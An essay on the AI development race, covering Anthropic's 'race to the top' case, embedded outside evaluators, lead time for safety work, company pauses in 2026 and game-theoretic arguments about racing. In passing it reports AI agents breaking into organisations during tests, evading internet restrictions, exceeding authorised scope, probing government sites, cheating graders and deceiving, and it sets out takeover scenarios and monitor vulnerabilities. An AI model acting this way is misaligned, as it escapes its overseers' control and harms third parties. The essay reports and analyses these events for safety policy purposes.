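Anthropic wrote that if alignment turned out to be practically impossible, its job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". It admitted that signs of this might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases could look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. A company in that position would have to announce that its main product was too dangerous to build. Matuschak complained that the essay never discussed anyone's incentives, although founders, funders and employees would have enormous incentives to speed up.

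The research argument supports staying close to the frontier more than it supports leading. Anthropic said it worried that careful researchers would only ever work with systems "far behind the frontier", but a company a few months behind doesn't have that problem. Anthropic itself took this approach at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

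Outside researchers can now do some of this work. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Outside researchers still need the developer's permission and can't decide which models to train. But as developers give them more access, safety researchers have less need to own a frontier model.

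### Embedded evaluators in 2026

The clearest recent test of the Race to the Top began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei promised in his plan to admit outside evaluators. According to the details Karpf quotes, the evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the promise.

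There are good reasons to want this kind of access. Evaluators used to do much of their testing on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company's own staff were using it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its systems and reacts to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone.

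The commitment spread further on 29 September, at least on paper. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

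- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" that checks them too
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that endorses what the president called "self-policing". The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. A company could therefore meet its commitment by doing much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

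Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing independent evaluation. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose terms differ considerably from those of Anthropic's agreement with METR.

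| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Each assessor sees selected models, data and documents for an agreed project |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Terms vary; Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |
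| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Company conduct | METR can report on incidents and on Anthropic's practices | No project checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, according to Mowshowitz |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms for METR at Anthropic, most of them based on Anthropic's own account. CNA also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report,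 needs the company's approval to publish.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's limits. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. However, Transluce accepts no payment, will publicly list what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than the survey it had proposed.

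These are useful projects, but they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them and makes the same criticism. He notes that OpenAI linked the projects to the White House Accord without mentioning the stronger promise Altman had made on 12 September. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to the control that OpenAI keeps over who investigates it and whom they may interview. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

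It is unclear how much of this would have happened without Anthropic. OpenAI had let outsiders in before. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it allowed two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate on site for a total of six days. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the US AI Safety Institute had agreements to test models from both companies even earlier, by November 2024. OpenAI was also under legal pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", in the same week that OpenAI announced the four assessors.

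OpenAI would probably have accepted some kind of outside assessment anyway, but Anthropic made employee-like access the standard that people now use to judge OpenAI. Altman's same-day pledge is hard to explain otherwise. A rival can match a promise quickly, but two months later OpenAI had matched only part of the practice. This is roughly what we'd expect if public comparison puts pressure on companies but nobody can force them to follow through.

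### Whether the evaluators are independent

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can work without the force of law. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He also expects evaluators either to depend on the company's money or to be paid much less than the engineers around them, which would tempt them to apply for jobs at the company.

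Funding is already a problem for independent evaluation. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

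METR, by contrast, relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies, though they do give it access and free use of their models. In May 2026, four months before the September pledge, it publicly criticised the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions. The review suggests that an evaluator can be independent in its judgments while still depending on the company for access, which the company could withdraw.

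### Three companies founded to make AI safer

Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic feared what advanced AI might do and decided to build it themselves. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board.

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to build advanced AI first. In May 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other co-founders, emailed Musk that they shared his fear of DeepMind's chief executive creating a dictatorship with AI. They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him create one too. Both emails became public through Musk's lawsuit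 against OpenAI.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a competitive race that would leave no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. Within three years, Amodei and several colleagues had left because of safety concerns to found a competitor.

Critics say each of these companies intensified the race it was meant to make safer. Each time, the founders made much the same argument, that somebody less trustworthy was going to build AI, so they should build it too. Any group that distrusts the current leaders can use that argument to justify joining the race. Even if each group was right about its rivals, the result was more companies competing for the same goal.

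It's harder to say how much faster AI arrived as a result. Several of Anthropic's future founders worked on the scaling laws that showed how to improve models predictably by making them larger, and Anthropic says this team led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI. That work probably sped up the field. But by Anthropic's account, the computing power used in the largest training runs was already growing about tenfold a year, so others might have reached similar results before long. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, but a commercial race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

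There is better evidence about Anthropic's own pace. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was therefore speeding up while it led on outside scrutiny, and the public knows about the speed-up partly because of that scrutiny.

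Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true, and that at other times the company had little choice. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz's main objection would apply even if every channel of influence worked. He thinks Anthropic's "top" safety practices are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, persuading every company to adopt them would make the companies only slightly safer, while Anthropic's presence at the frontier pushes them all to go faster. He considers this a poor trade, especially as Amodei admits that a company can exert influence from second place. Amodei would have to reply that the practices can keep improving,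 and that companies used to matching one another on safety will match the better practices too. This reply depends on there being enough time to develop those better practices.

When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in 2025 why he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that neither the company nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took seriously the charge that Anthropic was making the race worse, but he thought a safety-focused company at the frontier could do real good through its research and its influence on policy and the rest of the industry.

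Defenders of this view sometimes say that one responsible company could make the whole industry safer. It might find an alignment method and share it. It might produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI systems to seek power, which would make every developer take the problem more seriously. Or it might show that a company can be careful and still make money, so its rivals could no longer claim otherwise.

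Sceptics reply that an alignment method could be a valuable trade secret, and that companies have shared little safety research that would directly improve a competitor's product. They also expect any evidence of danger to be ambiguous enough for people to interpret as they like. Defenders answer that a company with an aligned AI could help others without publishing the method, for example by using its AI to check whether their systems are safe. They add that not everyone would have to understand the evidence, since governments and customers could rely on the few experts who did.

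The argument may weaken as AI becomes more capable. When a careless developer's system can do only limited damage, it helps a lot if most companies follow a good example. But once a single system could design a weapon that kills everyone, one company that ignored the example could cause a catastrophe. A careful developer would then need to influence all of its rivals, including foreign ones that don't compete for the same recruits or answer to the same legislators.

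## The case that a lead buys time for safety work

A developer with a lead can stop improving its AI for a while and still be first. Suppose a company builds a system that can do most AI research by itself, and its closest rival needs another six months to match it. The company can spend up to six months studying and correcting that system before it builds a stronger one. If the rival were level, it would move ahead as soon as the company stopped.

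Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He expected an intelligence explosion within a few years and wanted the United States to enter it well ahead of China, so that it could give up part of its lead for extra alignment work if necessary.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a company with a lead it could use for safety work. The fictional OpenBrain finds signs that its best system is misaligned while a Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending it carries on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other it slows down, goes back to weaker systems whose written reasoning its researchers can follow, and builds up again from there. OpenBrain can do this partly because the US government gives it most of its American competitors'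 computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The AI Futures Project later added that this ending was its best guess at how people might muddle through with some luck, and that it didn't recommend aiming for it.

A developer can use up its lead only once, so it has to recognise when the dangerous stage has arrived and keep the lead until then. A follower can catch up faster than expected by stealing a model or by *distillation*, which means training its own model on a better model's answers.

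Getting the lead can also use up time. Suppose a company gains three months on its rivals by hurrying, and this brings the dangerous stage twelve months closer for everyone. The world then loses twelve months of preparation and gains three at the end. This helps safety only if a month of work at the dangerous stage is worth more than four earlier months. A country that gets ahead by restricting its rival's supply of chips doesn't bring the dangerous stage closer.

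### How far ahead the leaders are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In 2026 it estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. The median time at the top of the index was about seven weeks.

These figures are only rough guides to a company's lead. The next top model may come from the same company, and a company may have a much better unreleased model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. For part of that time, Anthropic was probably further ahead than outsiders could see.

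By late November, the top American companies were nearly level. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index.

Chinese developers are further behind. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In a November essay quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei similarly writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One commenter on that post thinks Chinese companies are starting to fall further behind because distilling American models has become harder, but gives no measurements.

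The gap in computing power suggests a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at about ten to one, which it equates to a lead of one or two years. Anthropic blames the shorter actual lead on smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped all three. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

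Most safety rules would barely shorten a lead of that size. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the testing and disclosure laws under discussion in America would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one or two years, a 2% increase in cost would shorten it by three to six days. Chip exports matter far more. The blog cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in computing power to about two to one. At the same rate, that would leave a lead of four to seven months.

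A developer needs a long lead for precautions that stop capability work altogether, because a six-month halt delays even a rich company by six months. It doesn't need one to test its models or publish a safety policy.

### How much time people want

In October 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research described four plans for dealing with misalignment, which differ in how much time people are willing and able to spend on it. He also guessed how likely an AI takeover would be under each plan.

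| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available | Greenblatt's guess at takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which treats lead time as a top security priority | 1–3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead | Part of a lead of 2–9 months | 20% |
| D | Ten to thirty worried employees at a company that won't slow down | Almost none | 45% |

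The biggest drop in risk, 25 points, is between D and C, where the world gains only a few months. But a company willing to use up its lead on safety work would probably also listen to its safety staff and allocate its computing power differently, so we can't credit the whole drop to the extra time.

The leads of late 2026 are too short for most of these plans. An American company that is level with its closest rival has less than the minimum lead for Plan C. The United States as a whole has a lead of perhaps 6 to 12 months, which is too short for Plan B unless it is the full 12 months. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be enough for Plan B.

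However, American companies could use the country's lead only if they all slowed down together. If Anthropic alone stopped for nine months, OpenAI would pass it long before a Chinese developer did. Amodei's September plan therefore asks the US government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors can discuss limits on the pace of progress, as Infobae reports.

This also weakens Anthropic's argument that a close race with China would push companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. The argument is plausible, but companies feel the same pressure from domestic rivals, and a 24-month lead over China would not widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

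The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two are compatible if export controls slow China by more than America slows itself. But a country that uses 12 months of a 24-month lead has only 12 left. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing and gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but someone would still have to decide how much of it to give up for safety.

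In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. That is much longer than any American company's lead over the others and, by his own figures, at least as long as America's usual lead over China. He expects coordinated pacing to provide this time, and he thinks it would let developers do alignment work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

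Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that even this would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

### When AI does the research

The value of a one-month lead depends on how fast everyone works during that month. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, which could make a lead more or less valuable.

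Let L be the number of months a follower would need to close the gap at today's pace of research. Suppose AI makes the follower's capability research f times faster, and makes the leader's safety research a times faster. The follower then catches up in L / f months, and in that time the leader can do

L × a / f

months' worth of safety work, measured at today's pace. With a six-month lead and invented speed-ups, the results are:

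| Speed of follower's capability research | Speed of leader's safety research | Months until the follower catches up | Safety work done, in months at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times faster | 2 times faster | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 times faster | 4 times faster | 1.5 | 6 |
| Unchanged | 2 times faster | 6 | 12 |

A lead loses value if AI helps followers build stronger models more than it helps the leader make them safe. That could easily happen, because researchers can often measure whether a model has become more capable, but it is much harder to check whether an alignment method has worked or only seems to have. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz notes a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that is typical of current models, AI's help with safety research is lagging behind its help with capabilities.

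The lead doubles in value, as in the last row, only if the leader has AI help that the follower lacks. Greater computing power could preserve that advantage, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of an AI researcher. But Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research. A leader that sells access to its best model therefore helps the follower catch up. Keeping the model private would protect the lead but reduce revenue.

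A leader that continues capability work can also use its AI to extend its lead. It gives up that advantage if it stops to use its lead for safety work, so it may be tempted to wait until the lead is a little longer. This temptation never goes away, because a longer lead would always be more useful.

Research had already sped up by late 2026. Mowshowitz reports that many forecasters shortened their timelines considerably because METR found in November that Anthropic's pace had increased. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline scenario, and Christiano sees a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks people have overreacted, though he agrees the world could pass a point of no return in 2027. If the more alarmed forecasters are right, the dangerous stage may come before anyone has the long lead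 Anthropic wants.

### Promises to slow down

The argument assumes that a leader will use its lead for safety work when the time comes. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and promised to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to success instead of competing with it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI has never publicly applied this test to a rival.

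In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

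Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

This condition is reasonable because stopping alone can let a careless rival go first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented odds. If the chance of things going right is about 80% when Anthropic hurries and 60% when another company does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by stopping alone.

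But this condition means that Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to pause in the current race, however worried it is, because the top companies are level and none has a significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is, and it has a financial reason to decide that its lead is too small to require a pause.

### What the companies did in 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. Press Trust of India reported the events behind OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters reported why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The table shows the situation in early December.

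| Company | What it held back | How long | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Safety concerns, according to Amodei | Released |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks in August | The Hugging Face attack | Resumed; its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Claude's break-ins at three organisations during tests | Ended |
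| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | OpenAI released newer models in November |
| OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | In tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | No incident; a higher internal standard | In force |

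The reasons for a pause are not always clear. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which its agents had probed US government websites. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns raised by its own researchers. Giving up that release was a real sacrifice, but the interruption was short, with a successor on the market less than eight weeks later.

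OpenAI stopped mainly because its systems had already done things they shouldn't have. Stopping then was better than carrying on, and it partly answers Yudkowsky's doubt that companies would react to warnings. But the argument that a lead buys time depends on a developer stopping before a system can do irreversible damage. If a company waits for an incident, the first clear one may be too serious to recover from.

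Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos is the clearest case of a company giving up a lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. Selected partners got a preview version in April, and Anthropic says it helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Holding back a release gives people time to prepare for misuse and can keep a powerful tool away from rivals. But it does little to slow the developer's progress towards superintelligence, because the developer can still use the model internally to build the next one.

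Anthropic's delay to pretraining affects development more directly. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The security work also helps preserve the lead, since a rival that steals the weights catches up immediately. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. He calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading companies are so close.

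Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may use the time and computing power for later stages of training on models it already has.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects these waits to matter more than the six-week delay because they recur with every new model and slow the cycle in which AI improves its successors.

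| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The lower row also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the rule would gain more time than most American companies could by using up their own leads, and it would not require any of them to fall behind the others.

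Tech Trenches doubts how much Anthropic has given up. Outsiders never saw the original start date for pretraining, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, both on time. Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing of 26 October, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The blogger accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside the company may be able to check the rest. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI, but a stock index was adding the company that day, so some funds had to buy shares.

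Anthropic slowed down when it was about level with OpenAI, even though its own policy didn't require a pause in that situation. According to one reader of Amodei's essay, he also says the company is moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which gives up some of its competitive position without stopping any training run. This is modest evidence that a careful company will accept some competitive disadvantage. Nobody has yet shown that it would stop for several months if a rival were about to pass it.

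### What the extra time would be for

Extra months help only if researchers know how to use them. According to Infobae, Hubinger says there is no plan. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up their work.

Amodei used to have a similar doubt about slowing down. He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what they would do with it. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive in any significant way, and he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and deceive, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong and how to build AI well.

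This is a good reason to think that a month of research is worth more now. Researchers can take a model that attacks its grader, change how they train it, and see whether the attacks stop. But we can't infer from this how many months they need. Even with plenty of evidence about today's models, researchers might still be unable to predict the behavior of much stronger ones, which is what Yudkowsky worries about.

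The value of a lead depends heavily on how much time safety work needs. The careful developer in the hopeful illustration loses control of its superintelligence 20% of the time. Suppose that extra safety work steadily lowers this risk, and that halving it takes either six months or five years.

| Time needed to halve the risk | After 3 extra months | After 12 extra months | After 24 extra months |
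|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 years | 19% | 17% | 15% |

If six months is right, a lead of one or two years would nearly solve the problem, and even three months would be valuable. If five years is right, the lead that Anthropic wants would remove at most about a quarter of the risk. Amodei's hopes are closer to the upper row and Lifland's fears to the lower one, though neither has put his view in these terms.

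The best time to slow down is when models are advanced enough to show the failures that matter but still weak enough for people to contain. Amodei thinks that time has come. If models become more informative as they become more capable, a developer might want to save its lead until later, but it would then be experimenting on more dangerous systems. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. Even in 2023, a pause could have given governments time to write laws and set up inspections, neither of which requires a deceptive model to study. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

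Lifland would also use the American lead to develop AI more slowly, but only as a fallback. He first wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

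## The case against racing, and whether rivals would hold back

Lifland would have the United States speed up again if China refused to slow down. Many American politicians and executives assume that China has already refused, and they see that as reason enough to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree that this would justify racing, even for a government that cares only about its own country. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and that the winner may gain less than it expects. They also think that racing makes a country's rivals more likely to race.

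### Why racing can look like the only choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. They find four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build it:

1. Somebody can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
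3. Every other country's security and prosperity will depend on who has that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

Supporters often add that AGI would bring enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases. They also say alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, so going slowly would achieve little.

The table below shows how supporters see the choice. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for country A, and the second is how good it is for country B.

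| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their size.

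### What racing adds to the danger

To begin with, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept all four assumptions and ask what a race would do to the risk of catastrophe. They describe five ways a catastrophe could happen:

- A misaligned AI takes over.
- A group that controls an obedient AGI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A country attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.
- Rapid advances cause one disruption after another until society can't recover.
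- Competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI, until humans no longer control society, even though each system does what its user wants.

Solving alignment would remove only the first danger. An aligned AGI might help with the others, but it wouldn't by itself persuade the loser of a race not to start a war. The dangers also continue after somebody wins, because a later system could be misaligned even if the first one wasn't.

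Racing makes all this worse mainly by taking away time. Legislatures need time to pass laws and governments need time to negotiate, and better AI doesn't speed them up much. Safety researchers lose time too. If a race doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models, or use it in their work, before a stronger one replaces it. They then know less at every level of capability than they would have without the race, even if Pachocki is right that progress in alignment comes with progress in AI.

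A race also makes some safety research less useful. Many researchers test models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. These tests help only if the developer can stop when a model fails, and a country that puts speed first will find it hard to stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are particularly worried about nuclear war. Better AI might find an enemy's missile submarines or help drones attack its command systems. A country that feared losing its weapons this way might use them first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, adds that governments can count planes and missiles but can't easily measure AI. Two rivals might therefore go into a crisis each believing it would win.

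Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would start a war just to stop a rival's AI project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A race would also make any conflict over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

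### How much the winner gains

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country may need a large lead in AI to dominate its rivals, for example fifteen steps rather than one. Supporters of racing, by contrast, tend to imagine that the first country to reach some level of AI will dominate everyone below it.

Such a gap would be hard to keep. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means a company can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A rival could therefore steal the leading model. It could also sabotage the project or bomb its data centres. An intelligence explosion might quickly open a large gap, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

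The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a country could win the race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Otherwise the rival would catch up. For example, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. The company said little about its methods, but its competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

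Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson note that leaders in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades. They think AI is different because those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how, whereas AI researchers can learn a great deal from papers, rivals' products and people who change jobs. But the most capable AI also needs advanced chips, so part of the American lead could last longer than they suggest.

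Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race and then use its strength to negotiate rules for safe AI. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not start a war in the meantime, and that the United States could then make China accept its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government, without unacceptable losses. They say he also took for granted that the United States would want safety rules once it had won.

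### How the best choice changes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their payoffs three times as the argument goes on. The table shows the results for one country.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | You race alone | Both race | Only your rival races | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| After counting the extra risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
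| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race if the rival races; otherwise it makes no difference |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

Counting the extra risks makes a race a worse outcome, but it doesn't change anyone's best choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy at the third stage, but this is true only of strict dominance. A country that races still never does worse than it would by holding back, and it does better if its rival races. Holding back becomes the better choice only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Their case therefore relies heavily on how much countries can gain from cooperation.

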